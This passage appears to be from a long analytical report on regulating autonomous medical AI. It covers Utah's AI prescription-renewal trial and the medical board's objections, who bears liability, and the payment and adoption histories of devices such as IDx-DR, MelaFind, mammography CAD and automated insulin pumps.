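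The board fixed the procedural problem a month later, on 21 May, when the members present voted unanimously to ratify the letter and to meet again with the AI office, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Both public members attended and explained why they hadn't signed, but the minutes don't include their reasons. Boyd described changes his office had made since the board complained.

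Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy organisation, backed suspension on 13 May. It warned that temporary supervision could become occasional checks, and that hurried physicians might approve whatever the software recommended. It wanted companies to record when clinicians override the AI and to keep enough information for investigators to reconstruct each decision.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, made a narrower request on 25 June, urging the board to oppose any move to unsupervised renewals until independent researchers had shown they were safe, effective and fair. The College argued that agreement between the AI and physicians was not enough, and that researchers should also look for problems the software missed, refills it wrongly refused, and worse results in groups that already get poor care.

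The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a wide range of views at a further meeting on 18 June. Mark Staz of the Federation of State Medical Boards said the federation had written guidance for AI that assists clinicians but none for autonomous AI. Michelle McOmber of the Utah Medical Association said AI should not replace care. She also suggested defining what AI can do now and extending it slowly, which is close to what the state was already trying to do. James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, objected that officials had asked how to run the programme before asking whether they should.

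Jonathan Olsen, a physician on the Utah Medical Licensing Board, suggested a working group. In slides published by the State of Utah, he proposed that it review what each AI system would be allowed to do, the evidence of its competence, and the plans for supervising it. The board has since set one up, and its *Agenda* (2026) for September included an update from the group.

New proposals now go through four steps, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy. The office does an initial review, independent clinicians and an advisory network assess the risks, the working group comments, and the company revises its plan, usually several times. Technical evaluators from outside the government will also vet future proposals. The board can now give its views early, but it can't veto a proposal because the AI office and the licensing division still make the decision.

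The state changed Doctronic's trial as well. It removed two drugs and required each group of drugs to qualify separately for lighter supervision. Utah's slides also list outside validation of the company's data, stronger requirements on medical records and continuity of care, and new terms and conditions to clarify liability. Some of these changes may have been under way before the board complained.

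The programme kept growing, and in October *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three more trials. By then, two of the state's main health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined the experiment, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). In a July letter published by Public Citizen (2026), 11 organisations opposed to AI renewals had asked the Federation of State Medical Boards to get boards across the country to oppose them too.

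Other states may have the same argument. By June, Delaware, Kansas and Texas had also passed laws letting regulators relax rules for healthcare AI trials, and seven more states had bills pending, according to the Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026). Those laws will have to specify whether a medical board can block a trial or only comment on it.

### Which objections held up

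| Objection | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The state should have consulted the board | Members heard about the trial after launch; the state later gave them a regular role | Other medical professionals reviewed the plan first |
| Refills need a doctor's judgement | Physicians wanted more information in 9% of the renewals the AI recommended | The software must ask about side effects and interactions, and patients need periodic visits |
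| Officials should suspend the trial at once | The company expected to move to automatic refills soon | A physician approved every renewal, and nobody had reported a serious incident |
| Financial motives overrode safety | Fostering innovation is one of the AI office's official aims | The board offered no evidence that officials stood to gain |
| Physicians will approve whatever the AI suggests | The reviewers worked for Doctronic | They questioned 9% of its recommended renewals |
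| Supervision will not last | The agreement lets it fall to 5–10% of cases | Doctronic was still in its first phase after about seven months |

The complaint about consultation was the strongest. More than two months passed between signing the agreement and the launch, enough time to show it to the board. The drug list also suggests that more reviewers would have helped, since the heart drug flecainide passed the original review and the state removed it only later.

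The case for immediate suspension was much weaker. Because a physician was approving every renewal, suspension would have prevented little harm, and it would have stopped the collection of evidence. The board could instead have asked the state to keep the trial in its first phase until independent evaluators reported, which would have protected patients almost as well as suspension. The American College of Physicians later asked for roughly this.

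Public Citizen's worry about inattentive reviewers is harder to judge. The physicians questioned 9% of renewals, so they were not approving everything. But they were checking a new and controversial system, and their attention may fade as they find fewer mistakes. The state could test this by slipping a few unsafe renewals into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Fear of losing income probably explains less of clinicians' resistance here than it did with SEDASYS. American doctors generally earn nothing for renewing a prescription between visits, though an expiring prescription may lead to a visit they can charge for. Doctors face a larger threat to their role than to their income. Adam Oskowitz of Doctronic told the Associated Press that he imagines doctors managing thousands more patients than they can today. A doctor with that many patients would mostly oversee software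 and see the difficult cases, and some doctors would hate this even if it were safe.

### What the medical societies want

Radiologists had a similar argument with developers six years earlier. After an FDA workshop in February 2020, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America asked the agency to delay creating a route to market for autonomous imaging AI. They thought the FDA probably couldn't give reasonable assurance that such software was safe and effective (RAPS, 2020).

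The ACR and RSNA had mostly technical reasons for asking the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI. Hospitals use different scanners and settings, software often did poorly on new groups of patients, and nobody had a reliable way to check that it kept working. According to Ridley, in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, the societies wanted the FDA to wait until assistive software was in wider use and had a documented record under supervision.

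The societies did suggest that autonomous AI could start by looking for emphysema, fatty liver or weak bones in people having scans for other reasons, and sending the results to their care teams. Radiologists often notice these conditions, but the finding gets overlooked in the report. The proposal suited radiologists' interests because it would not have taken work away from them. It also made sense for safety. Software that adds a finding can cause needless tests, but a radiologist still reads the scan, whereas a radiologist may never read a scan that software reports as normal.

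Later evidence partly supports the societies. Researchers had to recalibrate Google's breast screening software when they ran it on live cases in Britain, which is the kind of problem the societies described. But the Córdoba trial found more cancers with a strategy that left low-scoring mammograms unread. The societies' warning that software might not transfer between hospitals still justifies testing it at each one, but no longer justifies refusing autonomous use everywhere.

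The American College of Radiology (2026) raised different concerns when it commented in February on a manufacturer's October 2025 request for the FDA to exempt some assistive imaging software from 510(k) review. Radiologists who answered the College's request for comments feared that hospitals would have to make sure the software worked, without dedicated payment for doing so. They were also unsure how the change would affect their liability. The College wanted to limit use of the exempted software to people who could read the scans unaided, and said AI should augment expert judgement, not replace it. It also asked the FDA to require manufacturers to join a national registry, and gave its own as an example. The registry would produce useful evidence, but the College has an interest in recommending it.

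The American College of Radiology approved its first practice standard for imaging AI at its 2026 annual meeting (The Cancer Letter, *American College of Radiology approves first ever Practice Parameter*, 2026). The College hopes to build an accreditation programme on the standard, which would require hospitals to show they can manage these tools.

In June 2025, delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, called for clinical AI tools that can explain their results and come with safety data. They also wanted someone other than the developer to judge the explanations. They went further a year later, when *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* described AI as an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker".

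Yet *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that delegates at the same meeting want laws requiring autonomous tools to work at the direction of the treating physician, as part of a physician-led team, and to have auditable evidence of safety. They also asked the association to study proposals for licensing AI.

These terms leave more room for autonomy than the slogan suggests. A cardiologist could assign a patient to an AI agent that then adjusts the patient's drugs without asking each time. The agent would act autonomously, but arguably still at the cardiologist's direction. Doctronic would have more trouble meeting these terms, because patients use its website without their own doctor's involvement.

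### What surveys can tell regulators

In the American Medical Association's November 2024 survey of 1,183 physicians, 66% said they used AI in their work, up from 38% of 1,081 physicians in 2023. A doctor who uses AI to draft notes counts as a user but may still refuse to let it prescribe. In the 2024 survey, 47% ranked stronger oversight as the regulatory change that would most increase their trust in AI.

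Blease and colleagues asked more directly about replacement when they surveyed 720 British general practitioners for *Computerization and the future of primary care* (2018). Of those surveyed, 68% thought technology was unlikely ever to fully replace doctors in diagnosis, and 61% thought so for treatment plans, but 80% thought it likely that technology would take over medical record-keeping. The survey predates today's chatbots, and its questions were about what machines would be able to do, not what doctors would permit.

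Surveys would be more useful to a regulator if they described a specific proposal. A doctor might oppose "autonomous prescribing" but accept software that renews a statin for a stable patient if its error rate is known and a company pays for its mistakes. Changing one detail at a time, for different groups of doctors, would show which detail matters most.

### Who answers for a mistake

William Hamilton, another physician on Utah's board, raised the issue of liability at the June meeting. American courts have decided few cases about autonomous medical AI, so how they would assign liability is still largely uncertain.

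When an assistive system gives bad advice, its maker can argue that a doctor made the final decision, but the maker of an autonomous system has less of an excuse because the system acts on its own within its approved limit. Since 2019, American Medical Association policy has required developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment to accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and recommended that they carry insurance for them. The company behind IDx-DR, the retinal screening software, accepted this responsibility and took out malpractice insurance. Its founder, Michael Abràmoff, has argued that developers should accept liability when customers use the product properly and for its approved purpose.

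The association's policy isn't law, and the FDA's rules can shift liability from manufacturers to hospitals and clinicians. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks most state-law claims that a device's approved design was unsafe. If SEDASYS had injured a patient while working exactly as approved, the patient might have been able to sue only the hospital and its staff. Makers of devices cleared through the 510(k) route generally lack this protection. Doctronic can't claim it either, because the FDA hasn't approved its software.

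A clinician who uses the AI off-label, outside its approved limit, is not negligent for that reason alone. A court would usually ask whether a reasonably careful doctor would have done the same, and the AI's approved indications could be part of the evidence. The manufacturer would argue that the doctor misused its product, and a promise to cover on-label errors wouldn't protect the doctor. The manufacturer could still share the blame if it had encouraged the use or failed to warn about a danger it knew of.

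**Physicians will be named as the prescribers in cases that nobody reviewed.** Utah requires a licensed physician to be the prescriber of record for every prescription in its trials. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, the physician approves each refill either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the software. In the later phases, most approvals will come through the protocol, so the physician will have approved a set of rules without seeing the patient's answers.

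Suppose one physician's name is on 50,000 renewals a year and reviewers read 5% of them. The other 47,500 go out unread. If one in 10,000 of those causes serious harm, that is about five patients a year harmed by prescriptions in the name of a doctor who never looked at their cases. A court might ask whether the protocol was reasonable and whether the doctor acted on warning signs. Doctors already face similar questions when they supervise physician assistants, but physician assistants, unlike the AI, can also lose their own licences.

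Utah's other rules protect patients better than they protect the physician. Patients keep the right to sue for malpractice, companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms of use, and each company must have insurance that covers the AI or set aside its own money. Setting money aside is weaker protection because a start-up that harms many patients may run out of money. Insurance can't restore a physician's lost licence. Complaints about physicians go to the Division of Professional Licensing, which also signs the agreements, so it could judge a physician for taking part in an arrangement it had approved.

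A fairer rule would hold the company responsible first for errors its software makes within the limit, and the named physician responsible only for the parts of supervision the physician controls. If a company refused to let its physician pause the software, the physician shouldn't be held responsible for what the software did next. The agreements could state this, which might also make it easier to recruit careful doctors.

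### What has lowered resistance so far

Supervised experience seems to help win clinicians over. Virginia Mason's nurses were nervous about SEDASYS at first but became its strongest supporters. However, the hospital had chosen the machine and wanted it to succeed, so its staff may have been easier to persuade than most. Many Swedish regions adopted AI-supported breast screening after a large randomised trial, though a radiologist still reads every scan there. This shows that good evidence can persuade clinicians to accept assistive AI, which is easier for them to accept than autonomous AI.

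Giving clinicians a formal role may also have helped. In April, Utah's board demanded that the trials be suspended, but by September its working group was a regular agenda item. The minutes don't show whether members had become less worried or had accepted that the trials would continue. Concessions to clinicians can also discourage adoption. The American Society of Anesthesiologists grew more cooperative after the FDA approved SEDASYS with a rule requiring anaesthesia staff on site, but that rule probably deterred the clinics that would have gained most from the machine.

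Insurance from the manufacturer may make doctors more willing to let AI act alone, and so may reviewing its decisions, but both ideas are still guesses. Utah could test the second cheaply by asking reviewing physicians, before their first case and again after their 250th, whether they would let the software send the next prescription unchecked. It should then compare their answers with how many planted errors they caught. If the physicians who missed the most errors had also become the most willing to let the software act unchecked, their acceptance would be a reason to keep supervising it.

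## Making a narrow approval pay

A clinic whose doctors would gladly use an autonomous system still has to afford it. A narrow approval can make that hard, even for a machine that works well, and the trouble tends to build in this order:

1. The approval covers only some of the clinic's patients, so the clinic spreads the machine's fixed cost over fewer of them.
2. If the regulator also wants a specialist standing by, the clinic pays for that person as well as the machine.
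3. Few clinics buy the machine.
4. The company sees few cases and earns too little to fund a large study.
5. Without new evidence, the regulator leaves the limit in place, and other clinics have no new reason to buy.

Ethicon had reached the last step with SEDASYS by the time it withdrew the machine. Outside money can break the loop, whether from investors, a government or an insurer willing to pay for each use.

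### A budget for one clinic

All the figures in this example are invented. A clinic performs 5,000 procedures a year and pays a visiting specialist $120 for each. A machine could replace the specialist for the 60% of patients who are eligible, or 3,000 procedures. It costs $60,000 a year to lease and maintain, plus a fee of $50 per use, so the clinic saves $70 each time it uses the machine. The break-even point is the fixed cost divided by that saving:

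$60,000 / $70 ≈ 857 procedures a year

Now suppose the regulator requires a specialist on site, at $300,000 a year:

($60,000 + $300,000) / $70 ≈ 5,143 procedures a year

| | Break-even point | Result with 3,000 eligible | Result if all 5,000 were eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No specialist on site | 857 procedures | $150,000 gain | $290,000 gain |
| Specialist on site | 5,143 procedures | $150,000 loss | $10,000 loss |

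If a specialist must be on site, the clinic would lose money even if the approval covered every patient it treats. Removing the on-site rule is worth $300,000 a year to this clinic, while extending the approval to every patient is worth $140,000. A company in this position should usually spend its research money on removing the rule first.

The result also depends on whether the specialist may treat patients too. If they could treat the 2,000 ineligible patients, the clinic would save $240,000 in visiting fees and come out $90,000 ahead. But a specialist treating one patient can't rush to another, and the FDA wanted SEDASYS sites to have someone free to respond.

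The budget assumes that the clinic pays the specialist. If an insurer does, the clinic saves nothing by using the machine and spends $210,000 a year on it, even without an on-site rule. The insurer could pay the clinic $70 per use, which would cover the clinic's costs and still save the insurer $50 a case. But that requires a billing code and a decision to pay, and both can take years.

Checking an AI's work can cancel the saving in the same way. Suppose a company charges $5 to renew a prescription, and a physician who costs $150 an hour spends three minutes checking each renewal. Each check costs $7.50, so the company loses at least $2.50 per renewal. If physicians check only one renewal in ten, the average checking cost falls to 75 cents per renewal. Companies therefore have a strong financial reason to want less supervision, whether or not the evidence supports it.

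Low sales also slow the collection of evidence. Each clinic in the example pays the company $210,000 a year. If the company spends $10 million a year, it needs 48 clinics to cover its costs. Those clinics would treat 144,000 patients a year, so in about eleven weeks they could supply the 30,000 cases needed to rule out a harm rate above 1 in 10,000. Two clinics would take five years to supply the same number of cases, and the company would lose about $48 million in that time.

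### IDx-DR: few restrictions and few sales

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, had a much easier start than SEDASYS. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness if not treated in time. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

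The FDA authorised the retinopathy software in April 2018 after an 89-day review, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Signals Fast-Track Approval for AI-Based Medical Devices* (2018). The article contrasts it with stroke software that the FDA had authorised two months earlier. The stroke software only alerts a specialist while doctors read the scan as usual, because strokes need treatment within minutes and a mistake could be fatal. Retinopathy develops slowly, so it was a better candidate for full autonomy.

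The indications cover people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and have not been diagnosed with retinopathy. No eye specialist has to be on site. More than 30 million Americans have diagnosed diabetes, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, so the permitted market was large even without the people the rule excludes.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the software on 900 people at ten primary care offices. The company locked the software before the trial, and office staff took the pictures after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images and scans of the same eyes, and a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. The researchers could compare the software's results with the centre's grades for 819 people.

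| | More than mild disease | No disease or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Software found disease | 173 | 65 |
| Software found none | 25 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5%. The margin on sensitivity was thin, and the data are compatible with a true figure as low as 81.8%. Forty people had no usable grade from the reading centre. If the grades for all forty had contradicted the software, sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

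Of the 581 people whom the software cleared, 25 (4.3%) had disease that called for a specialist. But it caught all 16 people with the most advanced form, and most of those it missed would be tested again the next year. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining eyes by hand caught between 33% and 73% of cases by the same standard. The researchers also tested the software in the kind of office that would use it, with no specialist helping.

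For more than two years after authorisation, doctors had no billing code for an eye exam read by software. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* recounts that the American Diabetes Association accepted autonomous AI in its 2020 standards of care. The body that sets quality measures for health plans also began counting AI exams. The American Medical Association's billing code for these exams, 92229, took effect in January 2021.

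Medicare at first let its regional contractors set the price. Several chose $54.51, but the contractor covering Kentucky and Ohio chose a lower price, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology. Medicare also declined to count a recommended $25 fee per use as a direct cost of the exam, according to the law firm WSGR. In November 2021, it set a national value by using the value of another code. The resulting rate was $45.36, according to *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023). The median price that the private insurer Anthem had negotiated in California and New York was $127.81.

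A clinic that received $45.36 and owed the software company $25 would keep about $20 for the camera and staff. If the camera cost $15,000 (an invented figure), the clinic would need about 740 exams to pay for it, even with free labour. At Anthem's price, it would need about 150. Many community health centres earn even less, because Medicare and Medicaid generally pay them a fixed amount per visit, so adding an eye exam brings in nothing extra.

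Wu and colleagues searched 11 billion insurance claims from January 2018 to June 2023 and found 15,097 for the retinal code. They estimate that their database holds about 40% of US claims, which would put the national total near 38,000, or about one exam for every 800 people with diagnosed diabetes. These national figures are rough because the database mostly covers privately insured people under 65.

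Other data are no more encouraging. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) describes research by Shah and colleagues on nearly five million patients with diabetes at 62 healthcare organisations. The rate of AI exams barely changed, from 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 to 58.6 in 2023. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, saw exponential growth. The flat rate may reflect a few early adopters that had already reached their usual volume, since more than 80% of patients who had AI exams were in the South.

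*AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looked at 16 million privately insured adults. Doctors billed for using AI software on these adults 14,133 times between 2018 and 2023. Of those uses, 10,575 were for the same heart test, so at most 3,558 were for retinal exams.

According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the makers of LumineticsCore report that more than 1,000 clinics have it. If each clinic did two exams a week, the total would pass 100,000 a year, more than six times the rate implied by the billing claims Wu and colleagues studied. Use may have grown a great deal since 2023, some clinics may rarely use the system, and others may do the exams without billing the code.

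### Children and teenagers

Doctors also use the software off-label on people under 22. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21 to an AI exam at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. All of the AI group completed an exam within six months, compared with 22% of those referred.

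That result mostly measures convenience, since the first group could have the exam without making another appointment. It still matters, because patients can benefit from an accurate exam only if they have it, but it doesn't show how accurate the software is in young people. The software flagged 25 of the 81 patients in the AI group (31%), slightly more than the 29% it flagged in the adult trial. Retinopathy is generally less common in the young, so some of these were probably false alarms. Abràmoff and colleagues had found lower specificity in adults under 65. They suspected that the software was mistaking reflections from the shinier surface membrane of younger retinas for disease, a problem that would be worse in children.

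Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, told Medscape Medical News that many private plans and state Medicaid programmes paid for the exam in patients younger than the approved age, even though this use was off-label, according to an article carried by MDedge. The company therefore gained some business outside its approved indications, which weakens its incentive to seek a wider approval.

### What held it back

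The label seems the least likely cause. It covered tens of millions of people, required no specialist, and did not prevent payment for patients outside it.

Payment explains more. The heart test that dominates the claims data had a national Medicare rate of $930.34, about 20 times the retinal rate. It got its code two and a half to three years earlier, but it also generated about twice as many claims per year with a code in Wu and colleagues' data, despite having far fewer potential patients. CRSToday's *AI Beyond the Clinic* credits the retinal code with moving autonomous exams from pilot trials to "broad deployment". The code was probably necessary, but the claims data up to 2023 don't show broad deployment.

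Price can't be the whole explanation either, because use stayed low among privately insured patients, whose insurers often paid much more than Medicare. Fortune (2024) attributes slow adoption partly to technical obstacles and the difficulty of fitting AI into providers' existing systems. In the main trial, about a third of patients needed more than one attempt at the photographs, and nearly a quarter needed drops to widen their pupils. These extra steps take up staff time, and someone must also enter the result in the patient's record and book the specialist.

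Yet in the study that Hutton describes, exams read remotely by a person rose by 185% between 2021 and 2023, while the number of AI exams stayed flat. Both kinds of exam need a camera and someone to use it, so those obstacles alone can't explain the difference. Clinics may already have had contracts with remote readers, trusted them more, or not known that the AI existed. The most plausible explanation is that low payment gave clinics little reason to adopt a new system when a familiar alternative was available.

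National screening programmes have a stronger incentive, because whoever runs the programme keeps the savings. England screened 2.2 million people with diabetes in 2017–2018, about 83% of those it invited, according to a 2026 review in Retinal Physician. The review estimates that using AI to sort the images could save £8–10 million a year. Scotland adopted automated sorting in 2011. A single payer makes adoption easier, but most national programmes have not followed Scotland.

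The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, is still in business. Investors led by the private equity firm KKR put $75 million into it in 2022, which gave it time that sales alone might not have. It has developed LumineticsGo, which uses a cheaper handheld camera and takes one picture per eye instead of two. With a cheaper camera, a clinic needs fewer exams to break even. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a company-funded study of the new system at eight primary care sites in 2023.

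The first autonomous retinal system also has competitors, because the FDA has cleared two others, EyeArt and AEYE-DS. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports trials of AEYE-DS in more than 1,200 patients. Competition may push down the fee that clinics pay, and the first system's maker paid to establish a device type and a billing code that its rivals can now use.

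### MelaFind: restricted to the doctors who needed it least

MelaFind, a device for examining suspicious moles, failed under a tighter label. Its handheld camera photographed the mole under ten wavelengths of light, and its software scored how disordered the mole looked. The device was assistive, since a dermatologist made the final decision on whether to cut the mole out for testing.

MELA Sciences struggled to get MelaFind approved. In November 2010 an FDA advisory panel voted 8–7, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks. The FDA approved it a year later for moles that had some feature of melanoma but that the doctor did not consider likely to be melanoma. Only dermatologists who had completed the company's training could use it. Other rules excluded moles that were too small, too large, ulcerated or in awkward places.

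Monheit and colleagues reported the main trial in *The Performance of MelaFind* (2011). The device flagged 125 of 127 melanomas (98.4%), but its average specificity was only 9.9%, so it also recommended removing about nine in ten harmless moles. This was a hard test because dermatologists had already selected most of the moles for removal. Their own specificity was even lower, at 3.7%. Following the device would have avoided removing about 150 of the trial's 1,505 harmless moles, but would have missed two melanomas.

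A dermatologist had little reason to pay for that. Insurers generally didn't cover the test, so doctors had to charge patients directly, and even a temporary billing code wasn't available until 2016. MELA Sciences took in less than $1 million a year in 2012 and 2013. In 2015 it bought a business that sells lasers for treating psoriasis and other skin diseases. Insurers did cover that treatment. The company renamed itself Strata Skin Sciences in January 2016 and stopped supporting MelaFind in 2017.

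MelaFind's main problem was that its result seldom changed what a careful dermatologist would do. The FDA also had good reason to limit the device to dermatologists. Family doctors know less about moles and might have valued a second opinion more, but they see many more harmless moles. MelaFind flagged most of these, so large numbers of healthy people would have been sent for minor surgery. A wider label would probably have increased sales but made care worse. A company with a useful product can sometimes get a narrow label widened by gathering evidence, but more evidence would not have helped MelaFind.

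### Mammography software that spread without proof

Computer-aided detection, or CAD, had the opposite history. The software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist, who still reads the whole image. The FDA approved the first system in 1998, and by 2002 Medicare was paying extra for the use of CAD. By 2008, radiologists used it on about three-quarters of screening mammograms in Medicare patients.

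Wu and colleagues note that early studies suggested CAD could raise detection by up to 20%. Lehman and colleagues tested this in ordinary practice in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015). They compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with CAD to 129,807 read without it, all at 66 US facilities between 2003 and 2009.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
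|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Radiologists found no more cancers with computer-aided detection (CAD) software than without it. The study did not randomly assign facilities or patients, so differences between them could have hidden a small benefit. But Lehman and colleagues also found that 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without CAD caught a smaller share of cancers when they used it. Some may have paid less attention to areas the software hadn't marked. Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD cost the United States more than $400 million a year.

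CAD was easy to sell because it took nobody's job and clinics could bill for it on top of the radiologist's reading fee. SEDASYS, by contrast, threatened the income of the people whose cooperation it needed. Payment may not be the only reason CAD spread, since some radiologists also feared missing a cancer that the software would have marked, but the extra fee lowered the cost of acting on that fear.

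The history of CAD also shows a gap in the argument that sales produce evidence. CAD was used in millions of cases within a few years, but the large study that found no benefit came 17 years after approval. Cases become evidence only if somebody records what happened to the patients and compares them with others. A company whose product already sells well has little reason to pay for that comparison, because it could lose the market if the result is bad. The separate payment for CAD lasted until 2017, when it was folded into new mammography codes.

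Sometimes a product gets used because it is being studied. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that almost 40,000 Medicare patients received AI analysis of a heart tracing in 2023, the first year of its billing codes. Manatt thinks a Mayo Clinic trial probably explains the number. One large health system can evidently produce more cases in a year than a new product might otherwise collect in several years.

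### New ways to pay for autonomous AI

Medicare's fee schedule for doctors is a poor fit for autonomous software. According to WSGR, the doctor's work is the largest part of most fees, so Medicare tends to pay less for more autonomous products, and software that removes the doctor's work also removes most of the payment. The rest of the fee covers equipment, supplies and staff, and Medicare still bases much of it on surveys of practice costs from the late 2000s.

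Medicare asked for advice on the problem in its 2026 payment rule. In July 2026 it proposed a new category, "Software as a Medical Service", for software that supports clinical decisions. WSGR describes these changes for hospital outpatient departments:

- The category would contain 36 existing codes, including AI retinal exams.
- Hospitals would receive a separate payment for each service, with no discount for doing several at once.
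- Twenty-one of the codes would move temporarily into payment groups for new technology while Medicare works out a permanent method.

For doctors' offices, Medicare mainly proposed the new name and asked for more ideas. This would be little help to LumineticsCore, whose natural customers are primary care practices. The category also covers particular services that already have codes, so a new kind of AI agent would still have to get its own code.

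Medicare issued the final hospital rule on 3 November (Muoio, 2026, *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*). Final terms can differ from proposed ones, so a clinic shouldn't base its budget on the July version. The final rule for doctors cuts the basic rate for most of them by about 2.3% in 2027 (Blake, 2026, *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors*). If Medicare otherwise values the retinal exam as before, a $45 payment will shrink by about a dollar, which in the earlier example comes out of the $20 a clinic keeps.

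The Health Tech Investment Act, which senators introduced in April 2025, would go further. It would place AI services in Medicare's new-technology groups for at least five years, at prices based on the costs manufacturers report. The bill was still in committee in July 2026. It would cover only devices the FDA has cleared or approved, so it would not help Utah's prescribing companies unless they sought FDA authorisation.

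Five years of dependable income could give a company with a narrow approval time to collect the evidence for a wider one. But insurers could also end up paying for years before anyone checks whether patients benefit, as they did with computer-aided detection (CAD). Congress could reduce that risk by making payment depend on outcome data, as Medicare did when it tied payment for new heart valves to a registry. Basing prices on manufacturers' reported costs has another weakness, because a company that lowers its costs may then be paid less.

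A fee per exam also doesn't depend on how well each product works. According to the review in Retinal Physician, when researchers tested eight retinal systems on the same London patients, the software wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible retinopathy. Among 1,000 such people, the best system would send 43 for a further check and the worst would send 614. With a flat fee, the insurer would pay both companies the same and also pay for the 571 extra checks.

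## Widening the limit

A company whose product sells still has to persuade the regulator to approve it for more groups of patients. Makers of automated insulin systems and of heart valves inserted by catheter have done this several times. Regulators first approved the insulin systems for teenagers and adults, and later for small children. They first approved the valves for people too ill for surgery, and later for healthier patients.

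### Insulin pumps that set their own dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and must take it every day. Too much insulin can cause seizures, coma or death within hours. An automated system connects a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump, and software adjusts the dose every few minutes. No clinician reviews these adjustments, so the system is autonomous, although the patient can watch it and switch the automation off.

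Medtronic expanded what its insulin pumps could do automatically before it expanded the group of patients who could use them. The MiniMed 530G, which the FDA approved in 2013, could only pause insulin when glucose fell too low. The MiniMed 670G, approved in September 2016, could also raise the background dose, but users still had to enter their meals and confirm correction doses for high glucose. Medtronic (2016) described this as part of a "phased approach" to full automation. Some later systems give correction doses automatically.

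The FDA first approved the 670G for people aged 14 and over with type 1 diabetes. According to Diabetes Self-Management's *Artificial Pancreas for Type 1 Diabetes Receives FDA Approval*, the device was unsafe for children aged six or under and for anyone who needed fewer than eight units of insulin a day. An error of half a unit matters much more to a child who takes seven units a day than to an adult who takes fifty.

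The FDA based that approval on a study of 123 people who used the system for two weeks with the automation off and three months with it on. Their average HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over the previous few months, fell from 7.4% to 6.9%, and they spent 44% less time with low glucose, according to diaTribe's *The FDA Approves Medtronic’s MiniMed 670G Hybrid Closed Loop System*. Later steps were based on similar studies, most lasting about three months.

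| Year | System | Group added | People studied | Average fall in HbA1c (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MiniMed 670G | Type 1, ages 14 and over | 123 | 0.5 |
| 2018 | MiniMed 670G | Type 1, ages 7–13 | 105 | 0.4 |
| 2020 | MiniMed 770G | Type 1, ages 2–6 | 46 | 0.5 |
| January 2022 | Omnipod 5 | Type 1, ages 6 and over | 240 | 0.7 in children, 0.4 in others |
| August 2022 | Omnipod 5 | Type 1, ages 2–5 | 80 | About 0.5 |
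| 2024 | Omnipod 5 | Type 2, adults | About 300 | 0.8 |
| 2025 | Control-IQ+ | Type 2, adults | 319 | 0.9, against 0.3 without automation |

Drug Topics (2024) gives the dates for Omnipod 5, and Healio's *FDA clears tubeless automated insulin delivery system for adults* (2024) gives the system's result in type 2 diabetes. Johnson's *Tandem wins FDA clearance for automated insulin delivery system* (2025) reports the clearance of Control-IQ+, a rival system from Tandem Diabetes Care.

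These studies are small for such a dangerous drug. Nobody in the first one had a severe episode of low glucose, but by the rule of three, finding no episodes among 123 people in three months is compatible with a true rate of nearly one person in ten per year. The studies gave better evidence about ordinary glucose control. A sensor that takes a reading every five minutes would take about three million readings from 123 people in three months, and these would show long spells of low glucose well before anyone had a seizure. Few other autonomous systems measure their effect on the patient so directly.

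Only the last study in the table, Tandem's randomised trial, had a comparison group. People in that group, who continued their usual insulin and received a glucose sensor, also improved, by 0.3 points, so about a third of the fall in the automated group might have happened anyway. Omnipod acknowledges that its type 2 trial had no comparison group. Some of the 2.1-point fall that Medical Device Network reports among Omnipod users who started at 9.0% or higher might also have happened anyway, because people chosen for a very high result tend to have a lower one next time.

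The legal route became easier as the FDA learned more. The 670G needed premarket approval. In December 2019 the agency authorised Tandem's Control-IQ software through the De Novo route, which let later systems, including Omnipod 5, use 510(k) clearance. To cover type 2 diabetes, the FDA extended the indications of software it had already authorised for people aged two and over with type 1.

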